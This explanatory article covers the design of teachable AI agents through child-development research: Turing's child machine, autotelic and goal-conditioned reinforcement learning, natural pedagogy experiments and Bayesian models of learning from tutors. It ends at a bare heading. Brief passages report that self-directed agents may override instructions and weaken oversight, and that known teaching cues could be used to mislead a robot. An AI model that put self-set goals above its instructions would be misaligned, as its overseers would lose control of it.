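# Designing AI agents that can be taught: what research on child development implies

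## What a teachable agent is and what is borrowed from children

A teachable agent is a robot or program whose skills and goals people can shape with ordinary teaching signals. A teaching signal is anything a tutor, human or machine, does to guide learning. Children respond to such signals from an early age, and several research groups have tried to reproduce whatever makes this possible in machines. Their work draws on developmental psychology, the study of how children's minds change as they grow, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains machines by trial and error.

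Suppose a robot arm has spent the morning pushing five coloured blocks around a table and can now pick one up without dropping it. A woman wants it to build towers, so she gives a demonstration by slowly placing the red block on the green one. The robot tries the same with the blue block but lets go too early, and she offers a correction, "No, lower." When the block stays put on the next try, she gives praise by saying "good". She then gives advice, "Use the wide one at the bottom." Finally, she suggests a goal by asking, "Can you make one with four?" The suggested goal concerns what the robot should attempt, while the earlier teaching concerned how to do the thing well.

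All of these signals are ambiguous. "Good" might refer to the grip, the choice of block or the tower. The demonstration might mean "red goes on green" or "make something tall". The robot can work out which meaning is intended only if its designers have given it a way to do so.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal to teach a machine like this is about as old as AI. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation, and estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write the program by hand. To find a quicker method, Turing (1950) asked, instead of simulating an adult mind, "why not rather try to produce one which simulates the child's?" The program would then be educated to develop an adult mind. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then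 try another.

Turing defined reward and punishment without assuming that the machine has feelings. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He had already taught one simple machine a few things in this way, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

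Five blocks can be stacked into a single tower in 120 orders. If a tutor can answer only yes or no, a robot needs about seven well-chosen questions to identify the order the tutor wants, and far more if it guesses whole towers at random. One sentence or demonstration can identify it at once. Turing therefore wanted extra, "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give orders in some language. He took Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can work through almost any medium if teacher and pupil can both communicate. He also suggested giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English by "the normal teaching of a child", pointing at things and naming them. He did not know whether this was a better start than chess, and thought people should try both.

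### Rewards, policies and goals

Reinforcement learning is the modern form of Turing's rewards and punishments. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) describe the standard setup in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the positions of the blocks and the gripper. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function returns a number. The agent chooses each action using a rule called a policy, which is usually learned. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

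A designer might give the robot at the table a reward of 1 whenever the red block sits on the green one, and 0 otherwise. The robot moves at random until it gets a 1 by luck, and training then makes the movements that led to it more likely. The resulting policy can only stack the red block on the green one.

A goal-conditioned policy is more flexible because it takes both the current state and a goal as inputs, so the same robot can build a tower or a row depending on the goal it is given. Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a compact description, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a phrase like "red on green", paired with a function that measures how close the agent is to achieving it. A tutor can therefore name a goal and leave the robot to check whether it has succeeded.

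Engineers normally give an agent its goals, but an autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") sets its own and rewards itself for reaching them. An autotelic robot left alone overnight might choose the goal "yellow touching blue", practise until it succeeds, and then move on to something harder. Curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic. An agent rewarded for encountering anything new will explore, but it has no representation of a goal, so a tutor has no goal to replace with a suggested one.

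Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen copies of an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They left each copy there for thirty hours without a task. The island reset every hour, but the agent's written notes carried over. The agents stacked towers, laid out pictures in cubes and invented a form of bowling. The researchers then set four tasks and compared these agents with thirteen newcomers. The experienced agents carried an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point, and the newcomers 3.5. The experienced agents had no advantage at building the tallest tower. One of them had wrongly noted that stacking blocks was unreliable, a mistake a tutor could have corrected in a sentence, and its towers improved once the researchers erased the note.

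How far such an agent chooses for itself is debatable. The starting files in the island experiment described the agent as curious and easily bored, which already steered its choices. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's self-set goals always stay within the limits of its implementation and its system prompt, the standing instructions its operator writes.

Models also choose goals differently from people. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a game where players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using one recipe they had found or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The people were university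 students, so the study doesn't directly compare models with children, but it is a reason to be careful with the word "childlike".

### Three ways of learning

Education researchers often classify children's learning by who starts an activity and who steers it. The adult does both in direct instruction, and the child does both in free play. *Accessing the Inaccessible* gives the example of free play in which children sit in front of a large pile of building blocks with nothing in particular to build. Guided play falls between direct instruction and free play. *The Theoretical and Methodological Opportunities Afforded by Guided Play With Young Children* (Yu, Shafto and colleagues, 2018) describes it as child-led and adult-assisted.

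They give the example of preschoolers learning about shapes. An adult lays out two ordinary triangles and two odd ones, such as a triangle standing on its point, and asks what makes them all the same shape. The children try to work out the answer while the adult helps with questions and encouragement. Under direct instruction, the adult would just explain that a triangle has three sides and three corners.

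The boundaries of guided play are not sharp. In *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?*, Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues (2022) count an activity as guided play only if the adult starts it with a learning goal in mind, while Yu and colleagues put more weight on the child's initiative. Skene and colleagues also found that studies differ widely in what they call guided play, and that guided play beat the alternatives on some outcomes and made no detectable difference on others.

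Olivier Sigaud and colleagues applied this scheme to AI research in a roadmap for teachable agents that they first posted in 2021 and revised in 2023.

| How children learn | Who sets up the activity | Who steers it | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Adult | Adult | Interactive learners |
| Free play | Child | Child | Autotelic agents |
| Guided play | Usually the adult | Child, with light help | Mostly missing |

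Interactive learners are machines that learn from a person's demonstrations, feedback or instructions. Sigaud and colleagues object that the tutor has to drive the whole process. The usual methods also store a demonstration in the learner's memory as if it were its own experience, which assumes that tutor and learner have the same kind of body and the same point of view. Every learner gets the same demonstrations, regardless of what it already knows.

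Autotelic agents can set their own goals, but most of them learn in isolation and cannot learn from a tutor. Other agents reason about a tutor's beliefs and intentions. They interpret the tutor's signals well, but few can keep acquiring skills on their own. Sigaud and colleagues scored existing agents against a checklist of what makes children teachable, and none met every item.

Their case for filling the gap starts with the people who will live with these machines. An agent with no goals of its own needs constant supervision, since somebody must think up each task, watch the attempt and judge it, and few owners of a household robot will put up with that for long. An agent that nobody can teach may get very good at things that nobody wants or that do harm. An agent that practises alone and still takes direction would avoid both problems.

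The argument is persuasive, but more so for some machines than others. Supervision is a burden only if it is expensive, and a large company can buy it in bulk or have another model provide it. A designer worried about dangerous goals could also choose not to build an agent that sets its own goals. The argument seems strongest for an agent that has to keep learning after deployment, in one person's kitchen or office, where nobody has specified the tasks in advance.

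### How developers teach language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are taught in bulk. After initial training on a very large body of text, developers show the model worked examples, often with answers written by stronger models (*On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, 2026). *WildTrace* (2026) describes two further steps. In preference training, developers take pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training favours those that score above the rest. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports using crowd workers to select preferred answers and test the model's safety, and a written constitution to describe the values it aims for. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists synthetic text among the training materials.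 OpenAI describes alignment work on GPT-6 Astra at stages from choosing pre-training data to grading answers in reinforcement learning.

Turing's complaint about information applies here almost unchanged. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass-or-fail reward or a preference label carries one bit per attempt, while full demonstrations carry far more but cost far more to collect. Written criticism falls in between. However, the critic is present only during training, and users want a good answer the first time. When Song and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way on attempt, criticism and revision, the revisions improved but the first attempts hardly did. So they trained the model to give, on its first attempt, the kind of answer it had reached after criticism.

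Designers therefore have to decide how long a comment's effect lasts. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish language that defines a task, language that redirects a single attempt, and language that changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour from then on. A user who corrects a coding assistant usually redirects one attempt, and the correction doesn't carry over to the next session unless the system saves a note.

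Teachability was once a question about block-stacking robots, but it is now a practical one. People who have never trained a machine now praise, correct and advise agents during ordinary work, and some of those agents can run for hours and keep their own notes. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight. They want agents to play in monitored, isolated simulations and to follow instructions strictly where improvising would be unsafe.

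### Two formulas for reading a tutor

To learn from a tutor's actions, an agent needs some account of why people act as they do. The usual one is noisy-rational choice: people tend to pick the better action but sometimes slip. If Q(a, g) is the value of action a to someone with goal g, the probability of that action rises with the exponential of its value:

P(a | g) = exp(β · Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, g))

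The sum is over all actions a′ available to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions.

If the red block is on the table and the tutor is holding the blue one, she can put it on top of the red block or beside it. Her goal is either a tower or a pyramid with two blocks at its base. For a tower, "on top" is worth 2 and "beside" is worth 0. For a pyramid, "on top" is worth 0 and "beside" is worth 1. With β set to 1, a tower-builder chooses "on top" with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A pyramid-builder mistakenly chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27.

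The robot sees the action and wants the goal, so it has to reason backwards. Bayes' rule does this by combining the probabilities above with P(g), how likely each goal seemed beforehand:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) · P(g′)

Here the sum runs over the possible goals g′. Suppose the tutor puts the blue block on top. If a tower and a pyramid seemed equally likely at first, the probability of a tower is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If she has built pyramids four times out of five, the same action raises the probability of a tower only to 0.45, so a pyramid is still the better guess. Another block on top, with the same likelihoods, would raise it to about 0.73.

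What the robot infers depends heavily on β. If β is 0, the tutor acts at random and the robot learns nothing by watching her. If β is 3 and the robot starts from even odds, seeing her place a single block on top makes it about 95% confident that she is building a tower, so a robot that overestimates how carefully its tutor acts will mistake a slip of the hand for a plan. The example also assumes that the tutor is only trying to build something. A tutor who slows down and looks into the camera is choosing her movements partly to inform the robot, and values that cover only the building don't account for that.

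## Recognising that one is being taught

If a woman slows down and looks into a robot's camera before she places a block, she is probably showing the robot something. If she stacks blocks while talking on the phone, she probably isn't. The robot can learn from both, but it can conclude much more from the lesson because the woman chose what to show it. The details she included are likely to matter, and anything she left out probably doesn't.

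An agent therefore needs a way to tell lessons from everything else people do around it. The best-known account of how human infants do this is natural pedagogy, a theory the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely summarised in *Natural pedagogy* (2009). It appeals to engineers because it proposes that infants recognise teaching by a few simple signals. Psychologists have argued about the theory since, and parts of it have not held up.

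### What infants are supposed to conclude from eye contact

Csibra and Gergely start from the problem that a newcomer who learns by watching often can't see why people do things the way they do. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, gives the example of cutlery. Eating with the hands is easier, and children prefer it, so a child who expects people to choose the most efficient method can't work out why anyone uses a fork. A teacher gets round this by showing the child the fork and making it clear that this is something to learn.

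Adults use signals called ostensive cues to show a baby that a message is for them. Csibra's *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy* proposes three that work on very young infants: eye contact, infant-directed speech (the high, swooping voice adults use with babies) and turn-taking, in which the adult responds each time the baby does something. All three single out the baby as the person addressed, and newborns can detect them and turn towards their source. In one experiment that Csibra describes, three-day-old babies could look at a photograph of a face looking at them or one looking away, and none favoured the one looking away.

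Noticing that someone is trying to tell you something is easier than understanding what they mean. Csibra's example is a foreigner who plainly wants to tell you something in a language you don't speak. An infant could likewise notice that an adult is addressing it before it starts working out what the adult means. Understanding the message takes inference, but Csibra thinks a simple built-in code could be enough for an infant to notice that it is being addressed, because a cue like eye contact has the same meaning every time.

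According to this theory, infants expect an adult who gives such a cue to refer to something, so they look where she looks. They also expect whatever she shows them to apply to the whole kind of object, not just the one in her hand. If she catches a baby's eye and then opens a blue box by pressing its lid, the baby should learn that boxes of that sort open that way.

This could make learning much faster. When the woman builds a tower for the robot, the bottom block happens to be wide, red and nearest her right hand. A robot that only watches must see several more towers before it can tell which property mattered. If it knows that she is teaching, and that lessons are usually about general rules, it can discount the block's position at once, because "nearest my right hand" would be a poor rule for building towers. But if the robot wrongly believes it is being taught, it may mistake an accidental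 detail for a general rule.

### Following an adult's gaze

Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, tested the theory on four groups of ten infants aged six and a half months. Every infant watched videos of a woman at a table with a toy on either side of her. She looked down at the start and turned to one of the toys at the end, and the groups' videos differed only in the two seconds in between. One group saw her look into the camera and raise her eyebrows. Another saw a moving cartoon laid over her head. The other two groups saw the cartoon and heard a voice say "Hello", one in infant-directed speech and the other in a flat adult tone.

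An eye tracker recorded which toy each infant looked at first after the woman turned. The researchers subtracted the number of trials in which the infant looked first at the other toy from the number in which it looked first at the woman's, then divided by the total, so guessing gives a score of 0 and perfect following gives 1. Infants scored reliably above 0 after eye contact and after the infant-directed "Hello", but not after the cartoon alone or the flat "Hello". Because they had looked at the woman's head for about as long when the cartoon covered it as when she looked at them (1.54 and 1.61 seconds per trial), Senju and Csibra concluded that eye contact does more than hold attention.

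A cartoon covering a woman's face is an odd comparison, though. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) instead had a woman look down and shiver, which a person might actually do and which addresses nobody. Twenty-two six-month-olds saw her shiver, look at them, nod with or without eye contact, or do nothing before she turned to a toy. They followed her gaze about as much after the shiver as after eye contact, and didn't follow it when she had done nothing. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that any eye-catching human action would prompt infants to follow gaze, and that a central claim of natural pedagogy was false.

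Within a month, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues replied in *For the record* that their critics had used one-tailed tests, which require less evidence than the tests in the 2008 study. With the stricter tests, only the results for eye contact were significant. Each infant had also seen all five actions, so eye contact in one video could have influenced the response to the next. The infants had looked at the woman's head for at least a quarter of a second less when she did nothing, so they may have missed the turn. Csibra and colleagues also objected that the critics had never defined "attention" separately from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

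The statistical complaint was fair, since the result for the shiver narrowly misses the usual threshold under the stricter test. But some of the critics later ran a larger experiment with 94 six-month-olds, in which different infants saw different cues, so one cue could not affect the response to another. Infants again followed gaze both with and without ostensive cues.

The claim that infants treat lessons as general knowledge has fared worse. Its main support was an experiment that Yoon, Johnson and Csibra published in 2008. Nine-month-olds watched a woman either address them and point at an object, or look at the object and reach for it. Screens then hid the object, and when they opened, the object had sometimes moved and sometimes been replaced by a different one. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, and those in the study looked longer at a new object if the woman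 had addressed them, and at a new location if she had only reached. Infants seemed to remember what an object was when someone was telling them about it, and where it was otherwise.

Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues tried twice to repeat this finding in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* and failed both times. They registered their plans in advance and analysed 24 infants in each attempt, as many as in the original. In the first attempt, only six of the 24 showed the full pattern. Csibra then pointed out differences in method, including one caused by a mistake in the original paper about how long the screens stayed closed, and the team adjusted its procedure to match. The second attempt found no memory bias, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The small samples leave some room for doubt, and the team dropped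 70% of the infants it tested in the second attempt, mostly because they looked away or fussed.

Eye contact and infant-directed speech seem to help six-month-olds follow an adult's gaze, but other attention-grabbing actions help too, and the best evidence that ostensive cues change what infants remember did not replicate. The cues also help less as children get older. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024), in *The development of social learning*, review a study in which 20-month-olds followed gaze equally well with and without eye contact, and another in which three-year-olds preferred to copy a person who used tools in the conventional way, whether or not she addressed them.

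It is also unclear how much of this infants are born with. *The cultural evolution of teaching* rejects the idea that they are born expecting to be taught, and credits general social tendencies instead. It notes that infants do not consistently prefer direct gaze, despite the striking result with newborns. Designers can build sensitivity to eye contact into a robot either way, but if children learn which signals to heed, a robot could perhaps learn this too.

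### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

Imitation can also show how infants interpret a demonstration, because they can copy either the movement or just its result. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds a woman who lit a lamp by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free on the table, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she was clutching a blanket around her shoulders, only 21% did. The researchers called this rational imitation. They proposed that the infants assumed the woman must have some reason for using her head if her hands were free, but had no choice if they were occupied.

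Two of the three later questioned the theory in *Beyond rational imitation*, written with Csibra. They pointed out that all the infants had also pressed the lamp with their hands, usually before using their heads. And if the theory counts both copying the woman and not copying her as rational, no result could prove it wrong. They proposed instead that the infants pressed the lamp with their heads because the woman was teaching them to.

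They tested this on 69 infants aged 14 months. Some watched a woman who called their name and made eye contact between presses. The others watched from a play area while a woman came in, got their attention with a buzzer and lit the lamp without looking at them. The infants copied more when the woman's hands were free, but only if she had addressed them. Of the 28 infants who used their heads, only three touched the lamp with the forehead, and ten started with the mouth, so they seem to have picked up something like "use your head" rather than an exact movement.

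The demonstrations differed in more than eye contact. The woman who addressed the infants sat about a metre away and stayed in the room while they played with the lamp. The one who ignored them worked two metres away and left before they played with it. This matters because children may copy partly for an audience, and *Young children use imitation to communicate* lists several studies in which they copied more faithfully in front of the demonstrator. Király and colleagues tested this with more infants a week after a friendly demonstration, with the woman either present or absent. They found no significant difference, though with 45 infants across three conditions they could have missed a modest one. In the third condition, the woman stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark. Far fewer infants copied her, so a friendly look alone is not enough to explain the copying.

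Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offer a simpler explanation for the original result. Infants may be distracted by the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket and take in less of what she does with her head. The researchers first repeated the 2002 finding, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the woman's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they weren't. Another group then played with the woman for five minutes while she was already in her blanket. Her hands were just as occupied during the demonstration, yet 11 of 15 infants copied her, the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. When red smileys distracted infants from a woman whose hands were free, only 8 of 15 copied her, but with groups this small the drop could be chance. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also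 reports that infants copied the head touch from memory but showed no sign of rational inference.

Distraction doesn't easily explain why the woman's free hands mattered only to infants she had addressed, since the blanket was there in both settings and the infants watched for about as long in each. Natural pedagogy doesn't explain what Beisert and colleagues found either. It is fairly safe to say that one-year-olds will copy an odd action if they notice it and see it work, and they may do so more when an adult is showing them. There is only weak evidence that they consider the adult's reasons for acting that way.

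Older children can faithfully copy even steps that contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. Király and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary, apparently because they took them for norms about how the task should be done. This doesn't always happen, and a 1976 study of tutoring reported no blind copying. Over-imitation is a good way to learn table manners, but a robot that copies its tutor's habit of tapping every lid twice wastes a second per jar, and one that copies her shortcut past a safety catch does more harm.

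### What a teacher leaves out

Teaching also affects what a learner does after the lesson. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers, aged four to six, a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling out a yellow tube made it squeak. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror that reversed the child's face. The experimenter told about a quarter of the children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. She gave others the same lesson but broke off immediately afterwards to write something down. With a third group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident, then made it squeak again on purpose. The rest saw no demonstration. She told all the children to play with the toy and see if they could figure out how it worked.

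| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had the complete lesson explored less on every measure than the other groups taken together. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so the difference isn't just that they stopped sooner. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children's inference was sensible. A teacher who knows a toy and wants to help would show everything it does, so if she shows only a squeak, the toy probably does nothing else.

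Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy has one function or several. If it has one, anybody who demonstrates it will show just that one. If it has several, a teacher would show only one with probability 0.1, while someone who stumbled on the toy would show only one with probability 0.8. After seeing a single function, the child's belief that there are no others becomes

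after teaching: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1) ≈ 0.91

after an accident: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8) ≈ 0.56

Both children have seen the toy make the same squeak. The taught child is now nearly sure that there is nothing else to find, while the other has learned hardly anything about the rest of the toy.

In the model that Bonawitz and colleagues use, the low probability for the teacher comes from her wish to be understood. Learner and teacher each reason about the other:

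P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P_learner(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

Here d is the demonstration, h is a hypothesis about the toy, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The learner asks what kind of toy would lead a teacher to give this demonstration. The teacher favours demonstrations that help the learner reach the truth.

Suppose a toy certainly squeaks and has a 0.5 probability of also having a light. A learner who doesn't consider how the teacher chooses what to show stays at 0.5 after seeing only the squeak, because the toy squeaks with or without a light. If there is a light, showing only the squeak leaves this learner's belief in the truth at 0.5, while showing both functions raises it to 1. A teacher who chooses each demonstration in proportion to the belief in the truth it produces will therefore show only the squeak one time in three. A learner who knows this and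 sees only the squeak raises the probability of "no light" to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. A teacher who expects such a learner will leave out the light only one time in five, which raises the learner's probability of "no light" to 0.83. Two rounds later, the figures are one in nine and 0.90, close to the invented figures above.

The interrupted lesson is the most useful case for a designer. It had the same announcement and squeaks as the complete one, so a robot that responded only to those cues would have treated the two lessons alike, but the children did not. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, even with no cue directed at them, but not after overhearing one given to an adult. This makes sense if the learner considers whom the lesson was for. Another child probably knows about as much as the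 listener, so a teacher would show both of them the same things. When teaching an adult, she might skip what adults already know or don't care about.

### Building a detector

Designers can give a robot a fixed list of teaching cues, let it learn its own cues, provide a separate channel for lessons, or have it infer from the situation whether someone is teaching.

The easiest option to build is a fixed list of teaching cues. The robot could treat a look into its camera or the sound of its name as the start of a lesson. It could also watch for motionese, the exaggerated, repetitive hand movements that people make when they show something to a baby. Ishikawa and Itakura note that these movements attract infants' attention to the action and can help them learn it. A camera can pick up slow, wide and repeated movements fairly easily, and unlike eye contact, they also indicate which part of the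 scene the robot should study. Cues can also mark where one step ends and the next begins. Ishikawa and Itakura describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds imitated a sequence better when ostensive signals divided it up.

The trouble is that people look at robots for all sorts of reasons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in twenty of the things the woman does near the robot is a lesson. She looks into the camera in 90% of lessons and 20% of other moments. When she looks, the probability that this is a lesson is

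0.05 · 0.9 / (0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.2) ≈ 0.19

so about four alarms in five are false. If she also slows her movements, and does this in 80% of lessons and 10% of other moments, the probability rises to about 0.65, as long as the two cues are otherwise unrelated. A robot should therefore add up several weak cues rather than wait for one decisive signal.

A learned detector starts with few or no cues and learns which ones are useful. *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* (Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence that infants can do this. Eight-month-olds saw identical animated objects in two corners of a screen, with a flashing red square around one of them. Infants of this age look at the square but don't normally learn from it. One group first saw each display together with a smiling face that said "Hi baby, look at this!" The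 face then disappeared, and the infants saw new objects with only the square. When they later heard the sound of one of the new objects with nothing on the screen, they spent 47% of their looking time on the corner where the square had marked it, and 20% on the corner where the identical unmarked object had been. Infants who had never seen the face split their time about evenly between the two corners, at 26% and 25%. Infants who had watched two puppets talking to each other did better than those who had never seen the face, but were less precise than the group who had, often looking at the corner that belonged to the other sound.

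The main group had only 16 infants, so this is modest support, but the arrangement is practical. A designer could build in a couple of reliable cues and let the robot learn others from what tends to accompany them. If a tutor always taps the table before showing something, the robot would learn to treat that tutor's tap as a cue.

Robot models of infants suggest that a learner could do without built-in cues. The robot turns its head at random, sometimes sees something interesting where an adult is looking, and gradually learns that the adult's gaze is worth following. One such model predicted that gaze following develops in stages. In *Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory*, Silverstein (2020) compared how infants of 6, 12 and 18 months followed gaze sideways and up and down, and concluded that the prediction was right and that infants learn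 to follow gaze through reinforcement. A robot trained this way would be good at finding interesting things, but it wouldn't learn that the adult had chosen them for its benefit. Even if it followed gaze perfectly, it would therefore have no grounds for inferring anything from what the adult left out.

The explicit channel avoids guesswork, because the woman presses a button or says "lesson" and the robot treats what follows as teaching. This suits a factory, where a trained operator deliberately records demonstrations. It works less well in a kitchen, where people correct a machine in passing and won't remember to press anything. A single button press also doesn't show whether a lesson was finished or interrupted, so the robot needs a signal that the lesson is complete before it draws strong conclusions from what was left out.

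Language-model agents have the same problem with written messages. A user who tells a coding assistant "we put the tests in a separate folder" may be teaching it a permanent rule or describing one project, and the assistant has to decide whether to save a note. A "remember this" command removes the ambiguity, but only when the user gives it.

Inference from context is the most demanding option and best fits the behaviour of the children in Bonawitz and colleagues' experiments. The robot estimates whether the demonstrator knows how the thing works, wants the robot to know, had the chance to finish, and was addressing someone who knows about as much as the robot does. Cues like eye contact still count as evidence on some of these points. The robot can also express its conclusion as a probability. With the figures from the toy example, a robot that thinks there is a 50% chance the demonstrator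 is teaching should expect her to leave out a second function with probability 0.45, halfway between 0.1 if she is teaching and 0.8 if she isn't. If she then shows only one function, the robot's belief that there is only one rises to 0.69, between the taught child's 0.91 and the other child's 0.56. However, somebody has to supply the robot with a decent model of what people know and want, and a poor model may do worse than a short list of cues.

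### When the detector is wrong

If a robot mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson, it learns rules that nobody meant to teach. For example, if a woman building a tower scratches her nose while glancing at the camera, the robot may learn that scratching is part of building a tower. Such errors can last, because the robot stores them as general knowledge and may apply them to every tower. Anyone who knows which cues the robot treats as signs of teaching could also use them to mislead it deliberately. Designers can reduce these risks by having the robot treat a new rule as provisional until it has seen the step repeated, or has left the step out and found that the tower falls.

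Missing a lesson is usually less serious. The robot still sees the wide block go at the bottom, but treats it as one more tower instead of advice, so it needs more examples and the woman has to repeat herself. This is merely tiresome when she is teaching it to stack blocks, but a missed lesson about carrying a hot pan could hurt someone. A designer might accept more false alarms for tasks with that kind of risk.

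Ending exploration too early is harder to spot, because it can follow from a correct judgement. The children in the complete lesson were right that the experimenter was teaching them, and they reasonably inferred that the toy had no other functions, but it had three more. Real tutors often leave things out because they are in a hurry, have forgotten, or never knew, and a robot that assumes their teaching is complete will then stop exploring too early.

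It helps to separate the robot's belief that the toy has no other function from its decision to stop exploring. Even at 0.91, there is a 9% chance of another function. If a minute of exploring would reveal it, and knowing about it would save twenty minutes later, the search takes one minute and saves 1.8 on average. An autotelic robot left alone overnight has plenty of time, so it could keep trying other parts of the toy long after the lesson. The tutor can help by saying that the toy does other things as well. If she is still in the room, the robot can ask her.

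## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

A robot may know that it is being taught and still not know which goal a demonstration is meant to show. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three blocks. The red and green blocks lie close together, and the blue one lies further away. The tutor wants the blue block next to the green one. If she moves the blue block, it ends up near both of the others, and the robot can't tell which one she meant. If she moves the green block to the blue one instead, the red block is left behind and the ambiguity disappears.

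Both moves achieve her goal with about the same effort, but the robot learns much more from watching her move the green block. Adults often choose the clearer demonstration when they know someone is learning from them. It is less clear that a robot should count on this, because it will then draw the wrong conclusion from anyone who is doing the task without trying to teach.

### Showing and doing

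Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, compared how adults demonstrate a task with how they simply do it, using simple games on a grid. In one game, 59 people moved to one of three goal squares. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The others earned one based on how well a partner, who didn't know where the goal was, did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one direction of approach made the target clearer from early on, while another looked for most of the way like a trip to a different goal. People who were showing took the clearer approach on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

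In the other game, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost two points, which gives eight possible sets of rules. The 58 players knew which set applied. Those who were just playing took an efficient route to the finish, while those who knew that another person would learn from their path wandered across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The second group returned to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first, and earned about as many points.

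Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The program inferred the tiles' true values more accurately from the paths of people who were showing, even though it treated everyone as just playing. A robot can therefore benefit from good teaching even if it isn't designed to recognise it.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) found that learners benefited mostly from what the tutor did, and little from knowing that the tutor was teaching. New participants watched the recorded paths and judged which colours were safe. Watching a path made for teaching raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5, while being told that the player was trying to teach raised them by a factor of only 1.14. In a further game, teaching paths more than doubled the odds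 of a correct answer, and telling the observers about the teaching made no difference.

That game had green tiles that could throw a player over the next square. "Strong" tiles did this three times in four and "weak" tiles one time in four, and the observer had to work out which kind a grid contained. People who were teaching jumped more often and took more jumps that could land them on a red square, which carried a penalty. A risky jump is informative even when it fails, because nobody would try it without expecting it to work. A robot that looks only at results would treat the failed jump as a mistake.

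There is some evidence that children also read demonstrations this way. *Communication in Action* reanalyses a 2012 study by Butler and Markman in which an experimenter, while tidying up, put a block on some paper clips and the clips stuck to it. With one group of children she first said "Look, watch this". With a second she placed the block deliberately but ignored the child, and with a third she dropped it and said "Oops!" The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard the announcement tried hardest to make the blocks pick up clips, with little difference between the other two groups. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern. All the children had seen the same clips stick to the same block, so the four-year-olds seem to have believed more firmly in a property when somebody had meant to show it to them. Ho and colleagues reproduce these results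 with a model of a learner who considers the demonstrator's wish to inform, but they built the model after the results were known, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

### Examples that rule out the alternatives

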